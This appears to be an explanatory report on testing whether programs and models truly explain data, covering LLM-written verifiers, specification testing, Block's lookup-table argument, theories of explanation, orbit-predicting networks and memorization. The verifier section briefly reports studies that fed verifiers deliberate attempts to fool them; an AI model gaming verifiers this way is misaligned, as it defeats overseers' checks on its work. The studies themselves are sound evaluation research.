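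A tester that shares the builder's assumptions tends to miss the builder's errors. *Verification Trap* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt falsely implied that a program's input lists would already be sorted. The language model writing the tests then produced fewer tests with unsorted lists, the inputs that could have exposed programs relying on the false assumption. Separating the builder from the tester offers little protection if both receive the same prompt.

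### When the verifier rejects correct work

A test meant to catch errors can also reject correct answers. Yin and colleagues asked 19 language models to write verifiers for 222 tasks, which ranged from booking changes to software repairs. They then ran the verifiers on 4,993 solutions the models had not seen, including unusual but valid ones, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool a verifier.

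| Model that wrote the verifier | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Even the verifiers from GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, failed to accept a third of the valid solutions. They also accepted some invalid solutions. If only one solution in ten were valid and these rates held, up to 42% of the solutions they accepted would be wrong.

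Many of the verifiers that resisted attacks well did so by rejecting nearly everything. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that had rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. In one task, a customer-service agent had to submit a credit-card application. All nine valid solutions included a harmless query that was missing from the verifier's list of permitted operations, so the verifier rejected them all. The model that wrote the verifier had not included the query in its own trial solution, and it submitted the verifier without a test in which a correct solution was accepted.

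Trying the verifier on one correct solution would have exposed most of these failures. Yin and colleagues recommend also trying it on other valid solutions, since a verifier that accepts only the expected solution is itself overfitted. More reasoning effort made little difference. With GPT-6 Astra in one setup, it raised acceptance of valid solutions by 2.8 points and lowered rejection of invalid ones by 2.3.

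Adding more checks can make a verifier worse. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent a description of the evidence its verifier would receive, a library of rules for fields such as banking, and nine principles for writing verifiers. One principle was to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. On customer-service tasks, agreement with the official verdicts rose from 0.56 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the agent had the description and the rules but not the nine principles, it wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, and agreement was only 0.25.

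On a benchmark of command-line tasks, even the full system accepted only 45% of the official solutions. The benchmark's own verifiers more often made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong work. Which error is worse depends on the use. A tester looking for bugs can investigate a false alarm, but a system that trains on accepted work can't learn from the correct solutions its verifier rejected.

### Checking every case

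The strongest possible test covers every input. This was feasible for tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 positions, but one version of another board game that Aguilar Martín used has more than 3 million. For a program with infinitely many possible inputs, the equivalent is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

The specification can still be wrong or incomplete. If it says only that a sorting program's output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it, so the specification needs testing too. *VeriContest* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs valid inputs with wrong outputs, taken partly from deliberately flawed programs, and checks that the specification rejects them. An empty output for the list 3, 1 would expose the faulty sorting specification. *VeriScale* (2026) goes further by using programs designed to exploit weaknesses in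 a specification, then trimming the resulting tests to reduce computation. Both methods test a finite number of wrong outputs, so they could still miss an unusual gap in the specification.

Even the complete check of tic-tac-toe required deciding which mismatches to count. The program listed legal moves in 880 positions where the game was already over. Aguilar Martín excluded these mismatches because a planner never uses the move list for a finished game. That is reasonable for a planner, but would not be for every other use of the program.

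In another experiment, Aguilar Martín added a rule that hides the centre square from both players, even after one of them has played there. A language model that had not been told this rule wrote a program that predicted every sampled move correctly, but the program was right about what the players could see in only 2% of cases. Checking every possible move could not have revealed the error, because the rule affects what the players can see but not where the pieces go.

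## Does predicting new cases show that a model explains them?

So far, this report has treated an explanation as a compact rule that also holds on new cases. Held-out data and falsification-seeking tests check whether a rule holds on new cases, but they evaluate only a model's answers. A model could answer every case correctly and still seem to explain nothing.

### A machine that talks from a table

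In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), considered a view of intelligence based on this test. On this view, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever someone types is intelligent. The philosopher then imagined a machine that could do this with a lookup table:

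1. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Programmers list all the strings that read as conversations in which one side's replies make sense.
2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge answers. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, and continues in this way until the hour is up.

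Block argued that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which can produce brilliant games without requiring any skill at chess.

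Held-out conversations cannot reveal that the replies come from this table. The programmers have already stored every conversation that lasts an hour or less, including those that are new to the judge. They could do the same for any other fixed length.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by arguing that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is. The difficulty in building it is the number of possible conversations. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing one reply to each possible remark would save space, but 50 remarks by the judge still allow 10^750 different conversations.

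But a tester can take a real model's physical limits into account. Suppose a table has room for a trillion replies. If the judge picks each remark at random from the 10^15 sentences, the table has a reply to the first remark in at most one in a thousand conversations, and to the second in at most one in 10^18. A machine that replies sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Real judges are more predictable than random choice, so unusual remarks make a better test.

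This argument rules out a pure table, but it doesn't show that the machine has the right rule. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Block suggests that a smaller table combined with tricks like this might do as well in the test as most people.

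The definition could also require an intelligent system to avoid impossibly large searches. Block answers that this concedes the point, because it is a condition on the system's internal processes. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

### Two accounts of explanation

Block was writing about intelligence, but a similar question arises about whether a table and a rule that give the same answers explain the facts equally well. The answer depends on what an explanation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes several accounts, including Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher's, in which a good explanation unifies facts by showing that many apparently separate ones follow from a few. The rule "double the input" replaces a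 thousand recorded facts about the doubling machine with one, while a table with a thousand rows leaves them unconnected.

According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), Kepler could predict the planets' positions to within a small fraction of a degree but could not explain why the planets followed his laws. Newton's laws explained those patterns and also unified them with the motion of moons, comets and objects on Earth.

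On James Woodward's account, an explanation must let us work out what would happen if somebody intervened. Philosophers often illustrate the idea with a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole's shadow on level ground is as long as the pole is tall. The rule "the height equals the length of the shadow" is compact and gives the right height for every new flagpole at that hour. Putting up a taller pole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow, say by waiting until evening, does not make the pole taller, so the rule predicts the pole's height without explaining it.

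We can use the rule, but not the three-row table, to correctly work out what the doubling machine would do if someone entered 7. We can't use either to work out what would happen if someone replaced one of the machine's gears. We could answer both questions with a model of the gears, so on this account that model explains more than the rule does.

A table listing the result of every possible intervention would contain the answers to all of Woodward's questions but would unify nothing, so the two accounts seem to disagree about whether it explains anything.

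*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which only an intervention can reveal the right law. An object circles a fixed centre, pulled either by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or by one that grows in proportion to the distance, as a spring's does. Both laws allow exactly the same circular orbit at radius 1, so no one could tell them apart even from an endless, perfect recording of that orbit, and testing on held-out data from it would not help.

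Suppose someone holds the object still at radius 2 and then releases it. Its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, its distance from the centre is about 1.98 under the first law and 1.84 under the second. Yuan and Liu assume measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. An observer who starts with no preference between the laws would choose the wrong one about 25% of the time after one release, but only about 1.5% of the time after ten.

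### Ptolemy's circles

In Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, each planet moves around a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre moves around a larger circle. Astronomers used this system to predict the planets' positions for more than a thousand years. According to a popular story, they added epicycles whenever its predictions didn't match new observations, which would make it an example of a wrong rule patched with special cases.

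Historians reject this story. Owen Gingerich set out to refute it in his American Institute of Physics lecture *The Greatest Myth in the History of Astronomy* (2017). According to *Deferent and epicycle*, historians who examined medieval and Renaissance books on Ptolemaic astronomy found no evidence of multiple epicycles for each planet. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 14* (2025) quotes Gingerich's count that Ptolemy needed 15 circles to calculate the longitudes of the Sun (or Earth), Moon and planets, while Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre, needed 18.

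The real history of Ptolemy's system is a bigger problem for the working definition than the myth is. The system was compact and predicted planetary positions on nights not used to build it, so it counts as an explanation under that definition, even though it was wrong about which bodies were moving.

On the unification account, Copernicus improved on Ptolemy by using the Earth's motion to explain several epicycles at once. A letter in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* (Physics Today) points out that some of Ptolemy's epicycles always had the same angle as one another. This is an unexplained coincidence in Ptolemy's system, but it is expected if the Earth moves around the Sun, because each of these epicycles reproduces the Earth's motion. Putting the Sun at the centre removed them all and also fixed the relative sizes of the planets' orbits. Copernicus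 then had to add other epicycles because he gave up the *equant*, Ptolemy's device for varying a planet's speed, so counting circles does not show the advantage of the Sun-centred system.

### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions.

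The network predicted very well on solar systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicted the planet would not move. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network new tasks, each with only a few examples. The correct answers depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine motion in Newton's mechanics. If the network had already learned to use these quantities, it should have generalized much like a model given them directly. Instead, it often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

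In another test, they trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions followed. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include the distance.

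Vafa and colleagues applied the same search to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law in all five samples. That model made its predictions from the two most similar stored examples, so it was essentially a lookup table. Its answers followed the law, while those of a network that had to infer the same quantities did not.

This comparison favoured the table. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a small planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two correct force values from each test orbit. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the network's predictions still produced a nonsensical formula.

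Learning about forces would also have done little to improve the network's predictions. The simulations left out the pull between planets, so Kepler's ellipses described the orbits as well as Newton's laws did. The study is good evidence that a model can predict orbits extremely well without learning Newton's laws, but it does not show that networks can't learn them.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling this network a "foundation model", a term for large models with broad training and many uses. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025. They gave the models 10 of the 450 force values for each orbit without saying that the numbers were forces, and most of the predictions were poor. This test is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

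### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two. The network never fully learned which intervals were close together, so it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

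Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the input positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the network received and measured how well they could read different quantities from its internal activity. In the table, 1 means a perfect fit.

| Past positions visible | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
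|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

The network seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued it when given 100 positions, which is a Keplerian method, but it represented the Newtonian force when given only two. The Keplerian network predicted better because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A tester choosing between them by accuracy on held-out orbits would therefore have rejected the Newtonian network.

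The Newtonian result is less of a discovery than it sounds. Liu and colleagues gave the network only two positions because they knew that, under Newton's laws, the current position and the previous one are enough to predict the next. A network with only those two can hardly avoid calculating something like a force, because it has to predict how much the planet's next step will differ from its last. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data.

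The Keplerian network may still have understood something. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that understanding comes in degrees, and that Kepler had some and Newton had more. This view fits these results better than treating a network as having either the true law or only a trick.

Better estimates of physical quantities don't guarantee better long-range forecasts either. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found this across their experiments in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, although training a network to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, did improve its forecasts of planetary motion. Using the physics to generate the forecast helped. For a simulated pendulum, a network that did this had a typical error of 0.22 radians over 20 seconds, compared with 0.88 for one that did not. The network that used the physics also had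 extra training data on acceleration and energy, which may account for some of the gain.

### When memorizing is right

Some cases follow no rule. English speakers form most past tenses by adding "-ed", but a learner couldn't work out from "go" that its past tense is "went". A program for past tenses needs a rule and a list of exceptions. The list looks just like the special-cased patches in the add-one program, but the "-ed" rule is right for most other verbs.

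Memorizing can even improve accuracy on new cases. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman defines a learning method as having memorized a training example's label if it predicts that label after training with the example but would be unlikely to do so without it. His argument concerns data with a *long tail*, where many kinds of cases are each rare but together make up a large share of the total.

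Suppose half of all cases belong to a few common kinds, and the other half are spread evenly over 10,000 rare kinds. Each rare kind has its own yes-or-no label, unrelated to the others. In a training set of 20,000 cases, about 3,680 of the rare kinds will appear exactly once. These kinds account for about 18% of future cases. A learner that stores their labels will get those cases right if it can recognize which kind each belongs to. A learner that ignores single examples has to guess and gets half of them wrong, which adds about 9 percentage points to its overall error.

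This would not help a table that recognizes only exact copies of its training examples, so the learner also needs a general way to tell when a new case is of the same kind as a stored one.

Later studies support the theory. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Feldman and Zhang confirmed it for image classification, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. The survey cautions that memorizing may do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

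Wrong labels are a difficult problem because a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable during training from a useful example of a rare kind, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization. For example, storing the label "wolf" for a photograph will make a model better at classifying wolves if the photograph shows the only wolf in the collection, but worse at classifying similar dogs if it shows an ordinary dog.

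### Which tables should a verifier accept?

A verifier can safely accept a table that covers every possible case if someone has checked every row. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for this. For a larger domain, the verifier should check that the program returns "no answer" for cases outside the table instead of guessing.

Exceptions to a rule need evidence beyond the record that prompted them. For example, a second speaker or a held-out sentence might also use "went" as the past tense of "go". If the exceptions take more space to describe than a better rule would, the main rule is probably wrong. For rare cases like Feldman's, the verifier can compare the model's accuracy on held-out data with and without the stored examples.

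Whether a correct table is good enough also depends on what its user wants to know. In the game ls20, the agent needed only its 24-entry table to predict how the player's pattern would change. But if the designers added a new pattern, the table would need four new entries, one for each rotation, and its existing entries would not show what those should be. A program that stored each pattern once and rotated it would need only one new entry.
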